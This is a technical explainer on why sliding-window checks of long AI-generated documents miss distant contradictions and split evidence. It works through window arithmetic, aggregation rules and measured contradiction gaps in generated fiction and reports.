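# Sliding-window checking of long generated documents and why it misses distant support and contradictions

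## What a sliding-window check does

Language models now write reports, contracts and summaries that run to dozens of pages. Some statements in them have no basis in the model's sources, and some contradict other statements in the same text. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations and have built programs to find them. A sliding-window check is one such program, for texts too long to examine in one piece. It examines a short stretch, moves forward a little, and repeats this until it reaches the end.

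Suppose a model writes a forty-page report on a manufacturer. On page 3, the report gives 2019 as the year the company's Leeds plant closed for good, but on page 40 it gives the plant's output for 2021. The check covers about a page at a time, so it examines both sentences but never compares them, and it misses the contradiction.

Real documents can have the same problem. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions of this kind in four long documents. In a software licence, for instance, one section caps an indemnity at 200% and a distant section exempts data breaches from any cap, though neither section is wrong on its own.

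### One check, step by step

The check works on claims, which are single statements from the generated text that can each be true, false or unsupported on their own. A verifier is the model or program that judges a claim against a piece of text. It checks for entailment, the relation in which one text makes a statement true. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) defines the verifier as a function that takes a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither.

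The window is the run of consecutive sentences or tokens that the verifier processes at one time. (A token is a word or part of a word, and English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word.) Successive windows usually share some text, called the overlap, and the distance the window moves at each step is called the stride. With windows of W sentences and an overlap of O sentences, the stride is W − O, and a text of m sentences needs (m − O)/(W − O) windows, rounded up. For example, windows of 25 sentences with an overlap of 10 move 15 sentences at a time, and a text of 1,000 sentences needs 66 of them.

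Those are the default settings of a system by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, which checks answers that a language model has based on retrieved documents. They also give an example small enough to follow by hand. The source has four sentences:

- Sentence 0: only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
- Sentence 1: only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity first.
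- Sentence 2: the free trial lasts 14 days.
- Sentence 3: eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

First, a language model splits the answer into claims, keeping every negation, number and date. It does this without access to the source, so the source cannot influence the wording. The program then cuts the source into overlapping windows, here two sentences long with an overlap of one, and the verifier judges every claim against every window. Finally, an aggregation rule combines the window verdicts into one verdict on each claim. In this system, a claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it, entailed if no window contradicts it and at least one entails it, and neither otherwise.

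| Claim in the answer | Sentences 0–1 | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all users | contradicted | contradicted | neither | contradicted |
| Users need not verify their identity | contradicted | contradicted | neither | contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | neither | entailed | entailed | entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days | neither | neither | neither | neither |
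| The trial includes priority email support | neither | neither | neither | neither |

The fourth claim is true, but the check misses it because confirming it takes sentences 0, 1 and 3 together, and no two-sentence window holds all three. This is split evidence, meaning evidence that settles a claim only when the verifier reads two or more separate passages together. The fifth claim has no support anywhere, yet it gets the same row of verdicts, so nobody could distinguish the two claims using the window verdicts alone.

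*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) tested a verifier on questions that need two paragraphs to answer, using claims that contained the correct answer. The verifier assigned entailment a mean probability of 0.103 when given one of the needed paragraphs and 0.560 when given both. Adding an irrelevant paragraph to a needed one raised the mean only to 0.127, even though the combined text was longer than the correct pair, so the amount of text does not explain the difference. Kumar scored separate retrieved passages, not overlapping windows, but a verifier has the same problem when a window holds only half the evidence.

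Yu and colleagues address this by adding a second pass over the whole source, which corrects the fourth claim. They tested it on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 model outputs with annotated errors, and scored whole answers as faulty or sound. The second pass raised recall, the share of real errors that a check finds, from 0.655 to 0.718. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, barely changed, going from 0.851 to 0.845. Higher recall means that the second pass flagged faulty answers in which the windows had approved every claim, so reading the whole source seems to have helped mostly by overturning approvals that looked right within a single window. Yu and colleagues connect the gain with scattered support, but that explanation fits the numbers badly, because rescuing a true claim removes a false alarm and should therefore raise precision.

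Aggregation rules also differ in how they handle disagreement between windows. Many systems keep only the highest entailment score, so they ignore contradictions and will pass a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) instead takes the strongest support found in any window and subtracts the strongest contradiction found in any window. It cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, so the largest window is the whole document and each claim needs at most 31 verdicts. Rules that give contradiction this much weight can reject a true claim because of one mistaken verdict among dozens.

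### Two different tasks

Source checking tests a generated text against the documents it should be based on, as in the free-trial example. The Leeds plant example calls for internal consistency checking, which tests a text's statements against each other. Fiction may have no source to check against, so *Lost in Stories* (2026) presents a benchmark that covers only contradictions within long generated stories.

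How well a system's citations support its statements is a poor guide to how well it avoids contradicting itself. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score reports from nine research systems on both, from 0 to 100. Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research scored 15 for citation support and 88.5 for consistency. The system with the highest citation score, 69, had the second-lowest consistency score, 80. The two scales are not directly comparable, but they put the systems in nearly opposite order.

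Windows affect the two tasks differently. In source checking, the claim is outside the text that the verifier searches, so all the evidence, but not the claim, has to fit into one window. In internal consistency checking, the claim and the earlier statement it contradicts are both in the text being checked, and the distance between them is called the gap. For the Leeds plant, the gap is 37 pages, so a check can find the contradiction only if it gives the verifier pages 3 and 40 together.

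If the forty-page report has 1,000 sentences with one claim each, testing every claim against each of the 66 windows takes 66,000 verdicts. Giving the verifier one window at a time and asking whether anything inside it conflicts takes only 66, because the verifier never compares passages that are far apart.

### Three designs that people confuse

The crudest way to check a long text is to truncate it, giving the verifier only as much of the beginning as it can read. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) tested the effect of truncation on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and by default reads at most 512 tokens, including the question. The study placed a short decisive passage at a known position in filler text. When the passage lay beyond the cut, Laya answered 26.4% of questions correctly, about the same as the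 27.0% expected from guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had seen the passage, so the score gave users no warning that the passage was missing. Laya is a text classifier, not a fact-checker, and the documents were synthetic, but truncation works the same way in a verifier.

Scanning every window instead compares each claim with every sentence of the text. Khan and T also tried this, with windows of 312 tokens and a stride of 156. Accuracy rose from 28% to 40%, but the scan required six to eleven passes through the model. Not all of that gain came from recovering lost text, since the scan also scored 7.8 points higher than a single 2,048-token window that held the entire document. Khan and T attribute the gain to short windows, which contain less filler to distract the model.

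A full scan would catch the Leeds contradiction because it would compare the claim about output in 2021 with the window containing page 3. But it cannot catch a contradiction when the evidence is split across windows. If page 3 said only that "the northern site" closed in 2019, and page 12 explained that the northern site is the Leeds plant, no single window would contradict the claim.

The third design, used in the opening example, compares a claim only with its neighbouring sentences. A window moves once through the generated text, and the verifier checks for conflicts inside each window. This can catch a contradiction between adjacent paragraphs, but not one between passages too far apart to fit in the same window, however plain the contradiction and however good the verifier.

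Fukui's experiment tested a similar design. One model instance that read a whole document found 87.5% of the planted contradictions (70 of 80). When five instances of the same model each reviewed their own sections and the program merged their reviews, they found 15.0% (12 of 80). Unlike a sliding window, Fukui's method divided the documents into fixed parts that didn't overlap. But the two halves of each contradiction went to different reviewers, much as they would fall in different positions of a short window. The run covered only one model and two documents.

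Some systems that search by meaning also use neighbouring sentences, so they can be confused with sliding-window checks. The method in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) finds source sentences that resemble the claim and adds the sentences on either side of them. The claim's own position doesn't affect which sentences it selects.

### Why windows came into use

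Early verifiers learned entailment from pairs of sentences and performed poorly on longer text. The five training sets used in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had average passage lengths of 17 to 80 tokens. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that such models failed in pilot tests on documents of 50 sentences or more. In one of its examples, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the source. The model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when given the whole document and the whole summary, but gave the unsupported sentence at most 0.04 when given one sentence of each at a time.

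SummaC turned this into a method that splits the document into blocks, normally single sentences without overlap. It judges each summary sentence against each block, keeps the highest entailment score, and averages these scores over the summary. With a verifier trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, this raised accuracy from 56.4% for whole texts to 70.3%, where chance is 50%. When the verifier was also trained on a second dataset, VitaminC, whole texts and single sentences both scored 72.1%. So even in 2021 the advantage of small pieces depended on how the verifier had been trained, although a version of SummaC that learned its aggregation rule from data scored higher on sentences (74.4%).

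Later systems used larger pieces of text. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, used large chunks because a claim may need several sentences to support it. Scirè and colleagues used a sliding window in the strict sense, with five sentences per window and a stride of one. When no single sentence supported a claim well, they also checked it against the whole document.

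The usual verifiers also had a hard limit on length. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) recounts that they were built on BERT and RoBERTa, encoder models that accept at most 512 tokens. Such models compare every token with every other, so time and memory grow with the square of the length. The common default was to truncate longer inputs. Schuster and colleagues worked with contracts averaging about 2,400 tokens, and cutting one of that length to 512 tokens would discard nearly four fifths of it. They judged the sentences one by one instead. They conceded that this does not directly support reasoning over several sentences, but they saw little harm from it in their contracts and articles, because most sentences there made sense alone.

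Windows also reduce computation, because the number of token-to-token comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Reading a 20,000-token text at once requires 400 million comparisons, while reading it in 40 windows of 500 tokens requires 10 million. On short news articles, however, SummaC was slower than a single pass over the whole document, handling about 430 documents a minute compared with 6,200. Methods that generated questions and compared the answers handled 20 to 40. Large language models could read more text but cost much more to run, and *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small verifier that matches GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the price.

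The length limit has since mostly disappeared. Laya's underlying encoder was trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens, so users can change its 512-token setting. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) say most deployed verifiers handle around 8,000 tokens, and they extend theirs to 32,000. A forty-page report of 20,000 words is about 26,000 tokens, which is too long for the typical verifier but fits in the extended one.

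A wider window did not by itself fix the mismatch in training. Going from 512 to 2,048 tokens gained Laya's released model only 6.2 points, compared with 21.6 for a version that Khan and T had trained on long documents. Wider windows are also slower. For a batch of eight texts that fill the window, going from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised Laya's response time from about 0.2 to 3 seconds. Oukelmoun and colleagues keep a small verifier for this reason. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) still cuts a long source into pieces, each as long as the verifier can take, with one sentence of overlap. These pieces are much larger than SummaC's single sentences, but *ENOKI* still combines their results by keeping the highest entailment score.

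## What can be proved about windows without an experiment

Simple arithmetic shows how much of a text a sliding window can compare, assuming the verifier judges each window only by the text inside it. The assumption fails if the check carries notes from one window to the next, or if the verifier learned a relevant fact in training, such as when the Leeds plant closed. Otherwise, the arithmetic sets a limit that a better verifier can't raise.

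### When two sentences share a window

If the sentences are numbered from 0, windows of W sentences start at sentences 0, S, 2S and so on, where S is the stride. Of the windows that contain a given sentence, the last to start reaches furthest forward. If any of them also contains the sentence d positions later, the last one does.

Say this window starts r sentences before the earlier sentence. Because a new window starts every S sentences, r can be any whole number from 0 to S − 1, and each value is equally common across the text. The window has W − 1 − r sentences left after the earlier one, so it reaches the later one only if r is at most W − 1 − d. Counting the values of r that qualify gives three cases, where O is the overlap, W − S:

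- If d is at most O, the two sentences always share a window.
- If d lies between O and W, they share one in (W − d)/S of positions.
- If d is W or more, they never share one.

With windows of 20 sentences and a stride of 10, two sentences that are 10 apart always share a window. Sentences 15 apart share one half the time, sentences 19 apart a tenth of the time, and sentences 20 apart never. The 37-page gap in the Leeds example is about 925 sentences, so only a window nearly as long as the report could span it.

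### A text of 400 sentences

A text of 400 sentences contains 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs of sentences. Windows of 20 with a stride of 10 cover it in 39 steps. Each window holds 190 pairs, which makes 7,410 in all, but neighbouring windows share 10 sentences and so count the 45 pairs among them twice. This happens at 38 places. Subtracting 1,710 leaves 5,700 distinct pairs, or 7.1% of the total. The same count for other settings gives:

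| Window length | Stride | Number of windows | Distinct pairs compared | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 3,800 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 39 | 5,700 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 381 | 7,410 | 9.3% |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 11,400 | 14.3% |

Increasing overlap is an inefficient way to compare more pairs. Cutting the stride from 10 to 1 takes almost ten times as many windows and adds only about two percentage points to the share of pairs compared, while doubling both window length and stride doubles that share.

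The share of sentence pairs compared also shrinks as the text grows, because the number compared rises in proportion to length while the total rises with the square of length. At 800 sentences, windows of 20 with a stride of 10 compare only 3.6% of the pairs. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions in organisations' policy documents. One of its collections has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.54 million pairs.

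A verifier can compare every pair of sentences without reading the whole text at once, but the number of readings rises steeply with the text's length. If the 400 sentences are divided into 20 blocks of 20 and the verifier reads every combination of two blocks, it needs 190 readings of 40 sentences each, compared with 19 for sliding windows of the same length. For 4,000 sentences, the numbers are 19,900 and 199. Even this scheme fails when a contradiction depends on three distant sentences, as in the "northern site" version of the Leeds example.

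### Why 7.1% is not the share of errors found

Pairs of sentences are not equally likely to conflict, and most couldn't contradict each other at any distance because they concern different matters. Windows of 20 sentences with a stride of 10 compare 7.1% of the pairs in the 400-sentence text, but the share of contradictions the verifier could detect depends on how far apart the conflicting sentences are. It could detect all of them if every gap were 10 sentences or less, and none if every gap were 20 or more.

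The highest recall a check could reach is the sum, over all gaps, of the share of contradictions with that gap times the share of positions at which the two sentences fall in the same window. If half the contradictions have gaps of at most 10, a quarter have a gap of exactly 15, and the rest have gaps above 20, the ceiling is 50% × 1 + 25% × 0.5 + 25% × 0 = 62.5%. These gaps are invented, and a ceiling for real texts requires measured ones. A real verifier will also miss some contradictions even when both sentences are in the same window.

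Repeating a fact can increase the share of errors that a sliding window can catch. If the manufacturer's report mentions the 2019 closure again on page 39, a window covering the end of page 39 and the start of page 40 could catch the error. The relevant distance is therefore from the error to the nearest statement of the fact. *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?* (Yang, 2024) includes this kind of repetition in a formal model of questions about long texts. In the model, each of k separate passages is λ sentences long and contains everything needed for the answer, and a sample of the text is enough only if it completely covers one of them.

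### When the evidence is in several places

Yang's condition also applies when the evidence is split across sentences. The window must then contain everything from the first sentence needed to the last, so d becomes the distance between those two.

In the free-trial example, the evidence for the seven-day extension is in sentences 0, 1 and 3. A three-sentence window would miss part of it because sentence 2, on the length of the trial, comes between sentences 1 and 3. If the policy had stated the length of the trial last, three-sentence windows would have been enough.

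Splitting the claim into smaller ones would shorten the stretch of text but not remove the problem. To confirm only that new users can have an extension, the verifier still has to connect sentence 1, which states who is eligible, with sentence 3, which states what eligible users get.

Some claims can be confirmed only by checking the entire document. A verifier can't confirm from one window that a report never mentions layoffs, or that a contract contains only one exception, because the rest of the text might contain a counterexample. The verifier may also not detect that text is missing. In Yang's example, a model that is asked for the first topic of a conversation but receives only a later part may name the first topic in that part.

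How often evidence is split varies greatly with the material. Yang examined 44 existing tests of long-text reading and estimated that the share of questions depending on a long stretch of text, or on several scattered ones, ranged from 0% to 90% across the tests. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, with annotators' judgments of 17 fixed statements against each. In the part examined for split evidence, 28% of the judgments that had any evidence drew it from separate places, and 81% of the contracts had at least one such judgment. Some of these places were pages apart. For example, a contract might let the recipient share information with its "Representatives" and define that word elsewhere to include outside advisers. Only the two clauses together show that the recipient may share information with third parties.

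In practice, scattered evidence was only slightly harder to find in these contracts. Koreeda and Manning's model read the contracts in overlapping windows and ranked passages by how likely they were to be evidence. With at least 64 tokens of text around each passage, a reader following the ranking had to read 4.85 passages to find all the evidence when it was scattered and 4.33 when it was continuous. With at least 128 tokens, the figures were 3.84 and 3.82. But the contracts averaged only about 2,250 tokens, so scattered evidence had little room to spread.

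### Four kinds of error

Windows can cause four different errors, and a change that reduces one often increases another.

| Error | What the whole text shows | What the check reports | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed contradiction | A conflict | No conflict | The conflicting passages never share a window |
| False "unsupported" | Support | Neither support nor conflict | No window holds all the support |
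| False contradiction | An exception that removes the conflict | A conflict | A window holds the rule without its exception |
| False support | No support | Support | One of many verdicts is wrong |

A check can miss a contradiction even when one window contains all the evidence for it. A method by Schuster and colleagues finds the highest support score and the highest contradiction score among the source's sentences, then reports whichever is higher. If the verifier correctly gives one sentence 0.8 for contradiction but mistakenly gives an irrelevant one 0.9 for support, the claim passes. Schuster and colleagues warn of this danger.

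Split evidence causes false "unsupported" verdicts more readily than missed contradictions, at least in source checking. A claim with several parts is true only if every part is true, so refuting one part refutes the whole claim. The verifier needs three sentences to confirm the claim about the extension, but sentence 1 alone refutes the claim that users need not verify their identity. The northern site is one exception. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *eTracer* that several sentences can together imply a contradiction that none of them states.

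Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found signs of this error in a source-checking experiment. They ran one verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on whole documents and then on the same documents in pieces of about 500 words, accepting a claim if any piece supported it. The verifier accepted claims 6% less often on average when it worked from pieces. To find claims that drew on more than one piece, they looked for those whose two-word sequences matched the whole document better than any single piece. More than 10% of verdicts on these claims changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, while the rate for the other claims stayed below 10% on 9 of the 11. Some changes were correct, since the verifier also rejected more of the truly unsupported claims when given pieces.

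### How a window cuts off an exception

Contracts and policies often state a general rule and then make exceptions to it. A non-disclosure agreement might forbid the recipient from sharing information with anyone, but later allow sharing with employees. The claim that employees may see the information is true, but a window that contains only the rule contradicts it.

Yu and colleagues' method rejects a claim if any window contradicts it, so one such window is enough. Suppose the exception comes d sentences after the rule. A window separates them if it ends at the rule or at any sentence between the two, which gives d possible end points. Windows end every S sentences, so some window separates the two in a fraction d/S of positions if d is less than S, and in every position otherwise.

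Overlap therefore offers less protection than it seems to. With windows of 20 sentences and a stride of 10, an exception 10 sentences after the rule always shares a window with it, but another window always contains the rule without the exception. Even if the exception is in the next sentence, some window leaves it out for one in ten positions of the rule. With a stride of 1, this always happens. That stride brings the most evidence together but also produces the most false contradictions, unless a later step corrects them, as Yu and colleagues' second pass over the whole source can.

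The cut can also produce false support. The rule alone supports the claim that employees may not see the information, so a check that keeps only the highest entailment score would accept that claim.

Placing the window around the clause being checked removes the dependence on where windows happen to end. Sami and colleagues do this when they compare clauses from different parts of a policy collection. They define two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. An exception can take the situation out of one clause's scope. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies and gave GPT-5.1 pairs of clauses that an earlier step had flagged. Judging the clauses alone, the model found 81 of the contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of context on either side of each clause, it found 76 and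 raised 5 false alarms. On a university's regulations, adding context reduced false alarms from 29 to 6, and the model found 43 of 50 contradictions with and without it.

Five clauses of context help only with exceptions that are close by. In Koreeda and Manning's contracts, exceptions were outside the passage stating the rule in 7% of judgments and 44% of contracts, sometimes pages away. Their best model did badly on these. When the correct verdict was the less common one for a statement, the model was right 72% of the time without such an exception and 0% of the time with one. Only 6% of the judgments with such an exception had the less common verdict, so the 0% is based on a handful of cases.

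### How scanning multiplies mistakes

False support can arise without any missing evidence. Suppose a claim has no basis in a 400-sentence source, and the verifier has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support in each window. A check that keeps the highest entailment score accepts the claim if the verifier makes this mistake even once. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 39 windows give the right verdict is 0.99^39, or about 68%, so the claim has about a 32% chance of passing. With the 19 longer windows, the chance is 17%, assuming that the verifier is as accurate on longer text. With the 66 windows of the forty-page report, it is 48%.

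If a check rejects a claim whenever it flags a contradiction in any window, the same arithmetic produces false alarms. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and the check rejects all 50. If it also rejects 32% of the 950 sound claims, it raises 304 false alarms, and only about one in seven of its rejections is correct.

*HALLMARK* (2026) documents a similar effect in language models that check whether citations are genuine by looking them up in several databases. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match. They caught 97–99% of the bad citations but also flagged 43–48% of the good ones, while a cautious rule-based check caught 82% of the bad ones and flagged 5% of the good ones. The aggregation rule is the same as for windows, although gaps in a database's coverage are not random mistakes.

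The 32% figure assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. The total could be as low as the original 1%, if the mistakes always fell on the same claims, or as high as 39%, if no two ever fell on the same claim. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the same upper bound when searching parts of a text for hidden watermarks. It tightens the threshold for each part as the number of parts grows, so that the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the text stays below a chosen level.

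Keeping the total error rate across 39 windows to 1% would require an error rate of at most about 0.026% per window. A threshold that strict is hard to set because it requires knowing how often the verifier errs at each score. Schuster and colleagues caution that their model's scores are not calibrated probabilities. A stricter threshold would also reject more true claims whose support is worded differently from the claim.

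Real mistakes are probably not independent. When windows overlap by half, most sentences appear in two of them, so one misleading sentence can cause two wrong verdicts. Mistakes also cluster on certain claims. Godbole and Jia found that, in summaries and long answers, verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. The risk of a mistake is far above 1% for such claims, and may be lower for claims that barely resemble the source.

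Godbole and Jia's comparison of whole documents with pieces also suggests that 32% is too high for checks with large windows. Fewer than 5% of verdicts changed from unsupported to supported when the verifier worked from pieces. But the 500-word pieces are longer than the 20-sentence windows in the example, and a document usually yields fewer of them, so chance mistakes had less opportunity to accumulate in the test.

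An aggregation rule can also rely less on a single extreme score. The learned version of SummaC sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 equal ranges and learns how much weight to give the count in each. Laban and colleagues chose this design because the highest score alone is sensitive to outliers. The learned rule can discount one stray high score among many low ones, but it cannot recover support that was split between windows.

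## How far apart contradictions lie in generated text

The number of contradictions a sliding window could catch depends on how far apart the contradictory statements are in real texts. *Lost in Stories* measured this distance in fiction written by language models. Studies of generated research reports describe similar contradictions but don't report the distances.

### How ConStory-Bench measures a gap

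The fiction benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model, o4-mini, converted stories and writing requests from seven public collections into these prompts. About 38% of the prompts give only a minimal plot. The rest supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

The same model then checks each finished story, using separate instructions for five categories of error: timeline and plot, characters, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. The categories contain 19 subtypes. For each contradiction, the model quotes both passages and records their locations. In one story, for example, a man has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald eyes in paragraph 17.

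*Lost in Stories* gives average positions and gaps for seven of the 19 subtypes, as percentages of the story's length. The fact position is where the story first establishes a fact, and the contradiction position is where the conflicting passage appears. The last column converts each gap to words in a 9,000-word story.

| Subject of the contradiction | Mean fact position | Mean contradiction position | Mean gap | Gap in 9,000 words |
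|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% | 2,790 |
| Absolute time (dates, seasons) | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% | 2,670 |
| Characters' memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% | 2,290 |
| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% | 2,140 |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% | 2,110 |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 2,100 |
| Narrative perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 420 |

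Perspective errors are unexplained switches of narrator, such as from "I" to "he".

The mean gap for geography is 31.0%, although the mean positions are 18.8 points apart. The gap is larger because it ignores order, and in some pairs the checker must have listed the later passage as the fact. Order doesn't affect whether two passages fit in the same window, so the gap is the relevant figure here.

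### Gaps compared with windows

The 25-sentence windows that Yu and colleagues use by default hold about 500 words, at 20 words a sentence. In a 9,000-word story, the average gap between contradictory statements is more than 2,500 words for geography and more than 2,000 for quantities. Only perspective errors usually fit in a window. Their average gap is 420 words, but two models raise that figure considerably. The other six averaged 90 to 300 words, or 1.0% to 3.3% of the story.

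Verifiers with larger windows do much better on a story of this size. A window of 8,000 tokens holds about 6,200 words, or two thirds of the story. But in a forty-page report of 20,000 words, a gap of 31% would be 6,200 words long and fill the whole window. The benchmark doesn't show whether gaps keep growing in proportion to length in texts that long.

Statements that contradict each other about geography or dates are almost as far apart as two sentences picked at random, which are separated on average by a third of the text's length. Those that conflict about memories, quantities, rules or names are somewhat closer together.

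An average gap alone doesn't determine how many contradictions a window can cover. If every geography gap were 31%, a 500-word window would cover none of them. If the gaps varied as they do between random pairs, about 11% would be shorter than 500 words. Because no gap can exceed 100%, the window would miss 27% of the contradictions even in the most favourable case, where those pairs lie at opposite ends of the story and the other 73% are just within 500 words. That pattern is very unlikely.

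The conversion to 9,000 words overstates the distances in the benchmark, because many of the eight models averaged in the table wrote much less than the prompts asked for. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 9,000 words per story, but GPT-4o wrote only 1,241, so its average geography gap of 44.5% was about 550 words. If each model's gap is converted using its own average story length, the mean geography gap is 1,400 to 1,500 words, still about three times the length of a 500-word window.

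The table also weights all eight models equally, however few errors they made. For memory contradictions, the average distance ranges from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but the reported error rates suggest that each of these two averages comes from roughly ten errors or fewer. GPT-5's averages for geography and world rules both come from only about five world-building errors in 1,990 stories. Differences between models in how far apart their contradictions lie are therefore mostly noise, and the averages across models are only a rough guide.

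The subtypes with the longest gaps are uncommon. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, gave 100 of the benchmark's prompts to newer models and counted the contradictions of each subtype. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories of about 9,400 words in one go, it made 9.29 contradictions per 10,000 words, including 0.31 each for geography and absolute time, 1.56 for quantities and 1.10 for memories. Weighting the seven average gaps by these frequencies gives an average of about 24% of the story's length, or 2,200 words in a 9,000-word story. This figure combines gaps from one set of models with frequencies from another, but it is probably a fairer summary than the 31% for geography.

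The seven subtypes cover only about half of the contradictions that Wan and Chen counted. The others include conflicting durations and breaks in causal logic, for which *Lost in Stories* gives no average gaps. One subtype, the abandoned plot element, may have no gap because the error is that the story never returns to that element.

Two biases in the checker could distort the measured gaps in opposite directions. The checker missed 45% of the errors in a test with planted contradictions, and if distant pairs are harder to find, the true gaps are longer than the measured ones. It also counts deliberate reversals as errors, so a surprise ending that overturns something from the first page would add a very long gap. The benchmark covers only English fiction that follows Western conventions, so its percentages may not apply to contracts or research reports.

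### Links between sentences in human-written documents

An older measurement seems to suggest that windows lose very little. In *Slide, Constrain, Parse, Repeat* (2023), Kumaravel, Naseem and colleagues built a parser that converts a document into a graph of its meaning, with links between phrases in different sentences that refer to the same thing, such as "the Leeds plant" and a later "it". The parser could handle only a few hundred tokens at a time, so it read long documents through overlapping windows. To see how much was lost this way, they kept only the human-annotated links with both ends in the same window.

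Windows of 400 tokens with an overlap of 200 lost about 8% of the links between sentences, compared with about 12% for windows of 200 tokens with an overlap of 100. Halving the overlap of the 400-token windows increased the loss by less than one percentage point, which fits the earlier arithmetic, where window length matters more than overlap.

These losses are small partly because of how the researchers defined a link. If a document mentions the Leeds plant ten times, the graph has nine links, each joining one mention to the next. The parser can find these links without any window containing both the closure date on page 3 and the output figure on page 40. Kumaravel and colleagues acknowledge that the first mention is often the most informative and that it is no longer in the window when the parser links later ones. The documents were also short. Those in the training set averaged 540 tokens,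 so a 400-token window covered most of a typical one.

The 8% is therefore a good estimate of how often a window is too short to show what a pronoun or name refers to in a short document. It is of little use for contradictions, where the verifier needs the particular earlier passage that states the fact. A model can also miss a link even when both ends are in one window. With the same windows, the parser scored only 38 or 39 out of 100 for its links, while a parser that made no mistakes would have scored between 88 and 92.

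### How many contradictions there are

In ConStory-Bench, the number of errors in a story grew roughly in line with its length, though the relationship was much stronger for some models than for others. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 means a perfect straight line.

The number of contradictions grows linearly with story length, as it would if each new passage had about the same chance of contradicting something earlier. If every pair of sentences were equally likely to conflict, a story twice as long would have four times as many contradictions. But the checker may also have missed more in longer stories. Wan and Chen found that in much longer texts, the number of contradictions a model reports rises far more slowly than the length, because the model can't list them all.

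*Lost in Stories* compares models by consistency error density, the number of contradictions per 10,000 words. Its results are for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.355 | 2,447 |
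| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 |

GPT-5 made about one contradiction per 88,000 words, and MiniMax made about one per 2,900. Counting errors per story would make models that write short stories look more consistent than they are. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Most models made more errors when given only a minimal plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words on those prompts and 0.39 when continuing an existing opening.

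Wan and Chen report far more contradictions in newer models, but most of the difference probably comes from how they checked the stories. When the models wrote a whole story in one go, the checker found 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna, about 70 to 80 times GPT-5's figure. Wan and Chen used a different checking model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and changed its instructions. In a trial on 20 stories, one change to the instructions nearly tripled the number of contradictions the checker reported, while the share that were real stayed about the same.

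The two studies also count differently. Wan and Chen point out that ConStory-Bench's released code counts the subtypes of error in a story, so three conflicting dates count once. Counted that way, their two models still had densities of 6.2 and 5.4. But their checker often reports one mistake several times. In another test, it listed a planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average. Densities are therefore useful for comparing models under the same checker, but they don't establish how many contradictions a reader would find.

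### Contradictions in research reports

Research reports restate the same figures in different places, which gives a model many chances to contradict itself. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks, gives the example of an investment report that lists the total market as $50 billion in the executive summary and $80 billion in the market analysis.

When a report's summary contradicts its market analysis, the distance between the two statements depends on how the report is organised. If the summary is on page 1 and the market analysis is on page 25, they are 24 pages apart. A check that compared the summary with every later section would catch the contradiction without comparing every pair of passages.

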